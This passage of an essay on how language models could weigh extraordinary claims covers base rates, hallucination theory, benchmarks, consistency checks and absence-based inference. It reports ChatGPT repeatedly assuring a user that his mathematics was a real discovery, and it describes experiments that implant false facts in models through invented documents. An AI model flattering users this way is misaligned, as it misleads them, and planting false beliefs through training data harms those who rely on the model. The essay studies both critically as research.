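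The last step is to skip claims that are merely specific, for the same reason that people can believe lottery results. One test is to swap the detail for a similar one and see whether the claim becomes much more probable. The bakery was no more likely to open on 14 March than on 15 March, so the date is no reason to check the claim. Replacing "the evacuation of Lyon" with "a fire in the cellar" makes the sentence much more probable, so the evacuation does need checking. A number needs checking only if it is far outside the normal range for its kind, such as a weight of 380 tonnes for the oven.

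### Roy Sullivan and the choice of class

The prior for a claim usually comes from a base rate, which depends on a *reference class*, the group of cases used to count how often the event occurs. The case of Roy Sullivan, a park ranger from Virginia, shows how much can go wrong in choosing one. The National Park Service's *Don't Get Zapped!* and Guinness World Records both credit him with surviving seven lightning strikes. Newman's *Incredible story of man who survived being struck by lightning SEVEN times*, on the Guinness website, puts the chance of one strike in an 80-year life at about 1 in 10,000. Raising that to the seventh power gives 10⁻²⁸. With a prior that low, a model would have to reject the record on almost any evidence, because the chance that Guinness had made a mistake would be far greater.

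Other published figures vary widely. National Parks Traveler (2008) starts from a lifetime risk of 1 in 3,000 and gets about 1 in 2 × 10²⁴, which it then calls bogus. The yearly risk it quotes, 1 in 650,000, would give a lifetime risk of about 1 in 8,000. The National Weather Service gives a lifetime risk of 1 in 15,300, based on the years 2009 to 2018. That is about a fifth of 1 in 3,000, and raising both to the seventh power widens the gap to a factor of about 90,000. The Washington Post Magazine (2013) reports a statistics professor's figure of 4.15 in 10³², which is lower still.

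Simple multiplication is wrong even on its own assumptions. If strikes are independent and a person can expect λ of them in a lifetime, the probability of exactly seven is

P(7) = e^(−λ) × λ⁷ / 7!

where 7! is 5,040. When λ is tiny, the first factor is almost 1, so multiplying the lifetime risk seven times overstates the probability about 5,000-fold. The professor's figure is what this formula gives for a lifetime risk of 1 in 9,000.

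The bigger mistake is to treat Sullivan as an average person. He worked for 36 years in a park that runs along the crest of the Blue Ridge, and lightning first hit him as he ran from a fire tower that had no lightning rods. National Parks Traveler says a proper calculation would need data on his occupation and location, and reports no known example of one. The formula can still show how much exposure matters. In this table, the ordinary lifetime risk is 1 in 10,000 and the multiples are only illustrations.

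| Exposure compared with an average person | Expected strikes in a lifetime | Probability of exactly seven | People needed to expect one such case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻³² | 5 × 10³¹ |
| 100 times | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 56 billion |
| 10,000 times | 1 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 14,000 |

"Park ranger" is probably too broad a class to explain seven strikes. Staff at Shenandoah National Park told The Washington Post Magazine that they could not think of another ranger or visitor struck by lightning in the previous 17 years. Sullivan must have been unusual even among rangers, perhaps because of where he stood and what he did in storms. Lightning also struck his wife once, in their yard.

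For the same reason, repeated strikes on one person are not independent. A first strike is evidence that the person is heavily exposed, though it does not itself make a second more likely. Suppose one person in 10,000 has 1,000 times the ordinary risk. About 8% of people with exactly one strike are in this group, compared with about 99% of people with exactly two. Later strikes are therefore much less surprising than the first. Torch's *Lightning Jackpot?* describes an Oklahoma livestock farmer whom lightning struck six times, most recently as he covered hay before a storm. If everyone in the United States had the same 1 in 10,000 risk, the expected number of Americans with six strikes would be less than one in a billion billion, so unless the reports are false, risk must be very unevenly spread.

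Finally, Sullivan became famous because of the strikes; nobody had picked him in advance. Given enough opportunities, extraordinarily unlikely things can occur, which the statistician David Hand (2015) calls the law of truly large numbers. Even eight billion people at the average risk used in the original calculation would almost certainly not include one seven-time victim. But if 14,000 people had the exposure in the table's last row, we would expect one such case.

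The number of people to consider when setting the prior also depends on the purpose of the claim. If a user asks who holds the record for lightning strikes, the answer will describe the most extreme case among billions of people, so the prior is the probability that at least one of them was struck that many times. If a model adds seven lightning strikes to a biography of an obscure accountant, the prior is the probability that this one accountant was struck seven times, which is far lower, even though the two sentences may differ only in the name.

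Sullivan's record may not be entirely true. The Washington Post Magazine found that nobody had witnessed any of the strikes, although newspapers reported that his doctor and the park superintendent had verified his injuries. Guinness has lost its files on him, and he also claimed to have fought off 22 bear attacks. But even if only three of the strikes were real, multiplying the lifetime risk for each would give a probability of one in a trillion, so the method would still fail.

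No rule determines the correct reference class. A very broad class ignores what is known about the case, and a very narrow one has too few members to estimate a rate. It is reasonable to try several classes and see whether the verdict changes. For the evacuation of Lyon, it hardly matters whether the class is French cities, inland European cities or large cities in peacetime, because long evacuations are extremely rare in all of them. The choice would matter for a Gulf Coast city in hurricane season, since most residents of New Orleans evacuated in 2005. If the verdict depends on the class, the model should use the whole range of priors rather than choose one number.

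### Whether models have a usable sense of plausibility

Nobody has counted how often most kinds of event happen, so a model will often have to estimate the prior from what it learned in training. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) tested whether models can distinguish degrees of unlikelihood. They wrote 70 phrases with four endings each. For example, baking a cake inside an oven is probable, inside an airfryer improbable, inside a freezer impossible, and inside a sigh inconceivable, meaning nobody can imagine what it would be.

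A group of 149 people sorted the phrases into these categories. They agreed with the researchers on 96% of the probable cases, 55% of the improbable, 63% of the impossible and 83% of the inconceivable. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable, 5.0 for impossible and 4.2 for inconceivable. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

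Hu and colleagues then measured the probability that five language models assigned to each ending after the start of the phrase. The models ranged from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to a Llama 3 with 70 billion. On average, all five ranked the categories in the expected order. A program that estimated probabilities by counting word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the first three categories from one another, or the impossible from the inconceivable. The models' rankings therefore reflect more than how common the phrases were.

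This result is encouraging, but the improbable events were things like washing your hair with detergent, which people rated almost halfway up the scale. The base-rate check has to separate one-in-a-thousand events from one-in-a-billion events, and *Shades of Zero* did not test that.

The models also had an easier task than they would have with their own false claims. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, with sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake", which is impossible but fits the topic of cars. It used 154 English pairs and, for models trained in Chinese, 57 Mandarin pairs. All the models did no better than chance at giving the possible sentence the higher probability, and many did worse. In the Pythia family, which ranges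 from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models did no better on these pairs than smaller ones.

The sentences covered only one kind of impossibility, an object doing what only a living thing can do. The failure is still relevant because an invented event usually fits the topic of the text around it. For example, a meteorite strike in a history of a village church may be unlikely, but it will be described with details that suit the topic, such as a date, a damaged roof and a vicar.

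Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, found better information inside the models. As a model reads a sentence, it represents the sentence as long lists of numbers. Lepori and colleagues took pairs of sentences from *Shades of Zero*, such as one probable and one impossible, and subtracted one list from the other. They averaged the differences over many pairs to get a direction that runs from impossible to probable. They could then compare two new sentences by how far each lay along that direction.

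In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions separated the categories as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better. They also worked on pairs like the explorer and the brake, which misled sentence probability. Results for smaller models were mixed. Lepori and colleagues then tried to predict how many people would call an event possible, using either the internal directions or the sentence probability of Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google. Their examples included these:

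| Event | People who called it possible | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The sentence probabilities hardly distinguish staying awake for five hours from staying awake for five years. The internal directions put the two in the right order, but the 25% they give for five years would be far too high as a prior, because it estimates how people vote rather than how often the event happens. A signal of this kind could pick out which claims need a prior, if the check has access to the model's internals while the model writes. The prior would still have to come from counts or explicit estimates.

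### What happens when the training data is wrong

A model learns its claims and its sense of plausibility from the same text, so a falsehood that appears often enough could corrupt both. Slocum and colleagues tested this by training false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, usually with 40,000 invented documents per fact. The 24 facts fell into four grades of plausibility. The two most plausible grades were recent events that the model could not have known about, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, and false but believable events from before its knowledge cutoff. Technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane, were less plausible. The least plausible claims, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square, contradicted basic knowledge.

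Most of the implanted facts persisted after a debate with another model that pointed out the contradictions, but those that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that contained it. This suggests that a separate check could catch falsehoods that a model uses in its own answers.

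The results were worse for plausible falsehoods. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller Llama model and trained a simple classifier to separate true from false statements using the model's internal representations. The classifier caught most of the false facts but missed every recent event and three of the five believable older ones. Even its successes may not show that the model disbelieved those facts, since the classifier may have reacted partly to the wording of the invented documents, which contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages.

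Thinking for longer did not help much either. Slocum and colleagues gave a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens to question its beliefs. In one case it recalled the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on 450°F. It also mattered little whether the invented documents cited famous institutions, fictional ones or none. The source of a claim apparently had little effect on the models, although weighing testimony requires taking the source into account.

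One of their results suggests how to ask a model for a prior. Before training, they had the model rate each false fact from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true), but these ratings only weakly predicted which ones the model would come to believe. The probability it gave to the false answer when it had to choose between the false and the true version was a better predictor, and explained about 60% of the variation on most measures. So it may be better to have a model choose between "Lyon was evacuated in 1994" and "Lyon was not evacuated in 1994" than to ask how plausible an evacuation is. The probability it gives is still not a base rate, and would need testing against events whose frequency is known.

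### Base rates that change

Even a well-chosen base rate can go out of date. In 2008, National Parks Traveler cited a National Weather Service estimate that a person's yearly risk of being struck by lightning was 1 in 650,000. The Weather Service's figure for 2009 to 2018 is 1 in 1,222,000. An error of that size rarely changes the result of the check, but some rates change much faster.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a recent example. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables, and many other results in computer science assumed it. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, according to *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (The New York Times, 2026). A computer had checked the proof, and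 other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026). *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) gives another refutation, based on an algorithm that one of Anthropic's models found without human input.

A model trained in 2025 would have given this event a very low prior, because experts had relied on the hypothesis for decades and AI had never overturned anything comparable. The news would look absurd if the model multiplied a small chance that the hypothesis was false by a small chance that an AI would be the one to refute it. Two separate refutations came in one month because AI systems had become much better at mathematics. Treating them as if they were independent would make the pair look even more absurd, and would repeat the mistake about Sullivan.

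A model can allow for such changes without knowing what they are. Let *q* be the chance that conditions have changed since its knowledge cutoff, *r*₁ the rate of the event if they have, and *r*₀ the old rate. The prior is then

q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀.

Suppose the old rate is one in a million a year, and there is a 5% chance (*q*) that AI has become good enough to raise it to one in 50. The prior is then about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the world has changed. For a claim about lightning, *q* is close to zero and the old rate can be used as the prior, but *q* may be the most important number in the calculation for a claim about AI made a year or more after the cutoff.

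A model should not use this allowance to excuse every claim of a breakthrough. In August 2025 The New York Times reported that ChatGPT had spent three weeks assuring Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no advanced training in mathematics, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption. He asked more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT kept telling him it was. He began to lose his belief in it when he described it to Google's Gemini, which rated the chance that it was real as close to zero.

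The base rate should also have kept ChatGPT from endorsing the theory. Suppose that one in a million people who develop a new mathematical theory in conversation with a chatbot have really made a major discovery, and that the chatbot endorses 90% of the real discoveries and 10% of the mistaken ones. Its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 9, so the probability that the discovery is real rises to only about 9 in a million. With a more generous prior of 1 in 1,000, it would still be under 1%. Asking 50 times adds almost no evidence, because the answers are not independent. Gemini had the advantage of starting without three weeks of enthusiastic conversation. A model checking itself could get some of that advantage by setting the prior from a statement of the claim alone.

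The events of October 2026 make it more likely that someone working with an AI has found important mathematics, but they raise the probability much less for a person in Brooks's position. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a proof that a computer had checked line by line, and such a check very rarely passes a false proof. Brooks had only a chatbot's assurance that his discovery was real, and chatbots give the same assurance to many people who have discovered nothing.

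## How reliable language models are as sources

Applying the odds rule requires an estimate of how often a model would make a particular claim if it were false. Research on hallucination provides part of this estimate. Theory explains why models invent obscure facts, and benchmarks measure how often they do. But nearly all of this work concerns ordinary facts, such as birthdays, and a model's error rate on these may be very different from its error rate on extraordinary claims, such as those about meteorites.

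### Facts seen only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model can state falsehoods because it has learned to predict text well. The proof concerns *arbitrary facts*, which no one can work out from a rule or pattern, such as what a woman called Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday. Someone who has not read about that lunch cannot tell the true report from thousands of false ones. A systematic fact, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, follows from a rule, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong.

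A tiny training set illustrates the argument. A town has 100 residents, and a model learns from ten notices, each correctly giving one resident's birthday. Three notices are about Anna, two are about Ben, and the other five are about five different people.

1. Count the facts that appear exactly once. There are five in ten notices, so the *monofact rate* is 50%.
2. Estimate what is missing. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, the monofact rate approximates the chance that the next notice will give a birthday not yet seen. If half the notices so far contain facts that no other notice repeats, many more such facts are probably still to come.
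3. Require calibration. In this setting, the probability the model gives to a group of statements must match how often such statements appear in the town's notices. About half of future notices will give new birthdays, so the model must put about half of its probability on birthdays it has not seen.
4. Work out how many of those will be true. The other 93 residents have 93 true birthdays and 33,852 false ones, and the model has no reason to prefer any of them. Only one in 365 of its new statements will be true, so about 49.9% of everything it writes will be a false birthday.

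A model that only repeated the ten notices would never be wrong. But it would give no probability to half of the notices still to come, so it would be badly miscalibrated. The general bound includes this tradeoff. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. For the model that only repeats, the first two terms are 50% each and cancel out. The third term allows for invented statements that happen to be true, and the fourth for luck in which documents the model saw. With ten documents the fourth term is larger than 2, so the theorem proves nothing about this town. With a billion documents it is about 0.02%.

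The third term makes the 2024 bound weak for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the term is 300/364, or 82%, and the bound gives no minimum error rate unless at least 82% of birthdays appear only once in the training data. It works better for lunches, which have far more false versions than true ones. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues replaced the third term with 2 divided by the number of wrong answers per question, which is about 0.5% for birthdays. Their version also covers models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a newly trained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. They also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly any higher than this minimum, so nobody could prove a much higher one.

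Ordinary training pushes a model towards calibration. It rewards the model for giving high probability to real text, so if the model could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, further training would tend to make that change. But calibration is a weak requirement, since a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day is also calibrated.

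Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on simple word-pair models, which are small enough to control completely. They trained the models on 10,000 film facts at a time, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often the facts repeated. As the monofact rate went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It could rise more slowly than the monofact rate because miscalibration also rose. They then repeated a small part of the training data, in some cases only 5%, which made the models overconfident about the repeated facts and reduced hallucination by up to 40%. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations.

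Kalai and Vempala note that their theorem gives no statistical reason to expect models to invent references, because most published articles appear in many places, including CVs, indexes and other papers' reference lists. Models have invented many references anyway, probably for reasons the theorem does not cover, such as a network having too little capacity to store every title.

### Unseen statements are not equally plausible

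Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration only if it also stops saying anything new. They define a model's *innovation rate* as the probability it gives to statements that were not in its training data. If there are at most K true statements, and U statements are missing from the training data, then on average at least 1 − K/U of that probability falls on false ones. In the town with 100 birthdays, U is 36,493, so at least 99.7% of the model's new statements should be false. If the model spreads its guesses widely, nearly all of them are wrong, and if it concentrates on one guess, that guess is almost certainly wrong. More training data would not help if the model kept saying new things at the same rate.

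In this framework, a statement counts as true if the source of the training data could have contained it. A model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" if it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia could never contain. In their own experiment, Das and Srivastava trained small models on 2,350 customer reviews and had people and other models judge whether each new text could be a review. The share that failed closely tracked the innovation rate, but the test has a similar limitation, because a text can pass as a review without being true.

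Both proofs assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but the base-rate check depends on some being more likely than others. A model's training data may mention neither a clock on a village church nor a meteorite strike on it, for example, but the clock is far more likely. Because the proofs exclude such differences, their bounds do not show that a model is unable to sort its own inventions by plausibility.

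Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, dropped this assumption because it would make scientific discovery by a model practically impossible. They separate out a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes fairly plausible without settling them. Let γ be the average probability that a frontier statement is true, weighted by how often the model makes it. The expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations on the frontier is then

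γ / (1 − γ).

If γ is one half, the model makes one discovery for every hallucination. If γ is 1 in 1,000, it makes 999 false statements for every true one. These ratios follow from the odds rule with a likelihood ratio of 1. When a model has no information about a statement beyond its plausibility, its assertion adds no evidence, so the prior odds don't change.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also found that the facts that lead to hallucination, those seen only once in training, are useful for discovery. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and to propose changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models whose training sets contained more of these facts proposed more of the published results.

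The monofact rate does not explain why GPT-3 said the Golden Gate Bridge had been moved to Egypt, because the bridge's location appears many thousands of times in the training data. The leading question is a better explanation. The theory matters more for real but unusual events reported only in obscure sources. If a single local newspaper reported that a meteorite hit a village church, a model would probably see that fact only once, and it may not reliably distinguish the remembered report from something it made up.

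### Measured error rates

The best-known measurement of a large model's calibration dates from 2023, when OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam. The model's confidence differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred responses, and by about seven points afterwards. Kalai and Vempala caution that choosing among four options is different from writing a statement. Calibration on free text is hard to measure because the same fact can be put in many ways.

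Later training reduces hallucination but has not removed it, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way people test models. On most tests, "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Scoring rules that reward abstention would change the incentive to guess. Georgia Tech announced a Nature version of the paper, titled *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

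*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, does penalize guessing. It asks models factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and refusals count as zero. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, with refusals and partial answers making up the rest. A rate of 81% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to 81% of those questions, not that 81% of all its answers were false.

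The table shows how these measures relate. The share of wrong answers and the two Claude models' hallucination rates are approximations calculated from the other published scores.

| Model | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | First version | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | First version | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | First version | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
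| Claude Fable 5.2 | Version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures date from November 2025. The newest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so an easier test does not explain Fable 5.2's result.

Models now make far fewer errors on such questions, mainly because they answer more of them correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's lead in June mostly to higher accuracy, and observed that accuracy tends to rise with model size. Models have improved less at declining questions they cannot answer correctly. Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it does not get right. Gemini 4 does much better, with a hallucination rate of 4% in its best configurations. But a low rate does not prove that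 a model is knowledgeable. On the first version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined almost everything.

### Why a good average says little about wonders

A 12% error rate cannot be used directly in the odds rule, because the rule requires the probability of one particular false claim and the benchmark counts wrong answers of every kind. Most of these are presumably unremarkable, such as the wrong court or the wrong year.

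As the example of the 100,000 bridges showed, a model can answer about 99% of questions correctly and still be wrong about most of the rare events it reports. This can happen even if the model is well calibrated overall. Suppose a model makes 100,000 claims with 95% confidence and 95,000 of them are true, which is perfect calibration, but only 10 of the 100 extraordinary claims among them are true. The overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point if 95 of the extraordinary claims were true instead. An ordinary calibration test could not detect the problem either, because a random sample of 1,000 claims would contain only about one extraordinary claim.

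No published test seems to have measured calibration on extraordinary claims specifically. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* provides the closest evidence, finding that confidence scores barely distinguished sound questions from ones with false premises. However, people had posted those questions on Reddit, so the false premises were at least somewhat believable.

### What it takes to show that errors are rare

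Developers could try to measure the false-report probability directly by checking a model's output and counting the inventions. This becomes expensive when the probability is tiny. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 300 checks find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million checks without an error. If each check took a person five minutes, this would be 250,000 hours of work, or about 125 years for one full-time employee.

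Even a model that just met the standard would probably fail the test. With a true error rate of exactly one in a million, it would get through three million claims without an error only 5% of the time. A model with a tenth of that error rate would pass about three times in four. A single error raises the number of claims that must be checked to about 4.7 million.

These numbers matter because whether to believe an extraordinary claim can depend on very small probabilities. In the earlier example, a model mentioned a meteorite strike unprompted in a church's history. The strike was 83% probable only if the model invented such strikes in 1 of every 10 million histories. Showing that the rate is that low would take 30 million histories without an invented strike, and the result would hold only for similar prompts.

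A program could read three million histories and pass only the extraordinary claims, perhaps a few hundred, to a person to check. But if the program missed half of the invented claims, the true rate could be twice the calculated bound. If a program also checked the facts and wrongly rejected one true claim in 10,000, it would report 300 errors in three million true claims.

Developers will have no certified false-report probability for most kinds of extraordinary claim. They can measure rates down to perhaps one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, but estimating smaller rates requires assumptions about how errors arise.

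### Asking the same question again

Asking a model the same question several times is a quicker, rougher way to measure its reliability. If its errors are arbitrary guesses, they should vary between attempts, whereas an answer it has learned should stay the same. The model that gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts clearly had not learned the date.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which Nature published in 2024. Their method samples several answers to one question. A language model then groups answers that mean the same thing, putting two answers together if each implies the other. This keeps "Paris" and "It's Paris" from counting as a disagreement. The final step computes how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

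semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of probability in group i. If ten equally weighted answers all agree, the entropy is 0. If seven say one thing and three another, it is 0.61, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% when the calculation ignored meaning and treated each wording as a separate answer.

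Later work has reduced the computation this measurement takes. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues trained simple classifiers to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal representations, so one answer can be enough. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead apply Turing's method to the model's answers. If two of ten answers appear only once, the chance that an eleventh will be new is about 20%. A high figure suggests that the model is drawing from a wide range of guesses.

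All of these methods detect inconsistency, so they can miss errors that a model makes consistently. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, though the word has only one D. The model erred because it processes text in chunks longer than a letter, not because it lacked knowledge. A related model that reasons step by step spelled the word out and counted correctly. False training data can also cause consistent errors, since a model may repeat a hoax in every sample if the hoax appears on thousands of websites.

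Leading questions can make a false claim look well supported. If a user asks ten times when the meteorite struck the church, a model may name ten different years. The high semantic entropy is a useful warning, but all ten answers agree that a meteorite struck, because the question assumed it. A program that scored each claim separately would rate the date as doubtful and the strike as well supported, even though the dates vary because there was probably no strike. It is better to ask a neutral question, such as what has happened to the church over the years, and count how often the answers mention a strike.

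### How much ten agreeing answers are worth

Unlike Babbage's independent witnesses, language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong options and the models erred independently, their wrong answers would match a third of the time.

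Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased. Better models are individually more reliable sources, but their remaining errors may be more alike.

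These studies used tasks with only a few possible answers, so wrong answers could easily match. Wrong answers about arbitrary facts can vary more. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models from different companies for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, they got three different wrong titles, each with a different year or university.

Agreement among answers is much weaker evidence when they share errors. Suppose an event has a prior probability of one in a million, and each of ten answers is certain to report it if it happened and has a 1% chance of reporting it if it did not. Each answer has a likelihood ratio of 100. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten answers falsely report the event is 0.01¹⁰, and the combined ratio is 10²⁰.

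If a tenth of each answer's errors come from a cause that affects all ten answers, such as a hoax in the training data, there is a 0.1% chance that all ten report the event falsely. This limits the combined ratio to 1,000, as with the earlier hoax that fooled every witness.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Likelihood ratio of ten agreeing answers | Equivalent number of independent answers | Probability that the event happened |
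|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁰ | 10 | Almost certain |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 200 | 1.2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| All | 100 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even if only 1% of the errors have a common cause, ten answers provide no more evidence than two independent ones. The bottom rows of the table are probably realistic for repeated answers from one model. Two different models should do better, but the 60% figure cannot be used to fill in the table because it measures how often models agree when both are wrong. The table requires how often the other models make the same error when one model is wrong.

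The rate at which a second model repeats a first model's false claims is easier to measure than a one-in-a-million error rate. A developer could collect 300 false extraordinary claims that one model has made and ask a second model neutral questions about the same subjects. Neutral wording matters because a model tends to become more confident in a claim that is already in its context. If the second model made none of the 300 claims, the 3/n rule would put its rate of repeating such errors below 1%. If it also reported 90% of the real extraordinary events that the first model got right, its agreement with the first model would multiply the odds that a claim is true by at least 90. If it instead repeated 60 of the 300 false claims, its agreement would multiply those odds by only 4.5.

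## When never having heard of an event counts as evidence against it

If someone had moved the Golden Gate Bridge to Egypt, the news would almost certainly have reached a language model, so the lack of any trace of it in the model is good evidence that it never happened. News of a burst pipe in a village school could easily fail to reach the model, so the lack of any trace is almost no evidence that the pipe didn't burst. The check therefore needs an estimate of *coverage*, the probability that an event of a given kind would have been reported and reached the model.

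### Goldberg's five conditions

People often dismiss a rumor by thinking that if it were true, they would have heard about it by now. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analyzed this inference in his book *Relying on Others* (2010) and his chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *Spreading the Credit* (Palermos 2015) gives the example of a father who can know that Madonna was alive this morning because his daughter, who follows her avidly on Twitter, seemed fine at breakfast. He relies on the premises that he remembers no report of her death and that a report would have reached him if she had died. Goldberg calls the second premise the truth-to-testimony conditional.

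Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, explains Goldberg's conditions with the case of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the story because she has seen nothing about it. Her inference is reliable enough for knowledge if five conditions hold:

1. A source exists. Some organization, such as The New York Times, tends to report this sort of thing.
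2. The source covers the subject reliably, which means that it finds out about such events and publishes them.
3. Enough time has passed. Victoria might expect a declaration of war to be on the newspaper's website within an hour.
4. There has been silence. She has come across no report of a war.
5. A report would have reached her. Her internet connection works, for example.

Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, merge the first three conditions into one. In their account, a source has good coverage of a subject when, for a high proportion of claims about it, a person who relies on the source has evidence for the claim if and only if it is true. The "if" means that the source misses few real events, and the "only if" means that it reports few false ones. Der Spiegel made the second kind of error in December 2012, when it published an obituary of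 the elder George Bush, who lived until 2018. When a source meets both requirements, not having enough evidence to justify believing that an event happened is itself enough evidence to justify believing that it didn't.

They also accept the philosopher Axel Gelfert's point that news has to spread beyond whoever first learns of it. A global news agency depends on reporters in the field, and national agencies depend on the global one. If any of them drops a story, the reader never hears of it.

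### What silence does to the odds

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that the absence of evidence for a claim is evidence against it whenever the missing evidence would have been more likely if the claim were true. In those cases, the popular slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false. For example, not having seen bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, unless nobody has looked or a friend in the cabin covers up any tracks. Stephens leaves open how much a failed search should lower the probability, but the odds rule gives the amount.

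Let *c* be the coverage of this kind of event, counting a report as having reached the model only if the model can recall it. Let *f* be the false-memory rate, the chance that the model would produce an apparent memory of the event if it had never happened. Silence then has a probability of 1 − *c* if the event happened and 1 − *f* if it did not, so

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − c) / (1 − f).

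The table uses a false-memory rate of 1% and illustrative values for coverage. It gives each event a prior probability of 50% to isolate the effect of never having heard of it.

| Event | Coverage | Silence multiplies the odds by | An even chance falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous landmark moved abroad | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| An athlete broke a national record | 0.7 | 0.30 | 23% |
| An incident took place in a village | 0.02 | 0.99 | 49.7% |

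Never having heard of the event all but rules out the moved landmark, makes the record doubtful, and doesn't change how likely the village incident is. An essay on the website Read the Sequences makes the same point about gaps in the fossil record. A missing fossil is only weak evidence that an animal never existed, because most animals leave none.

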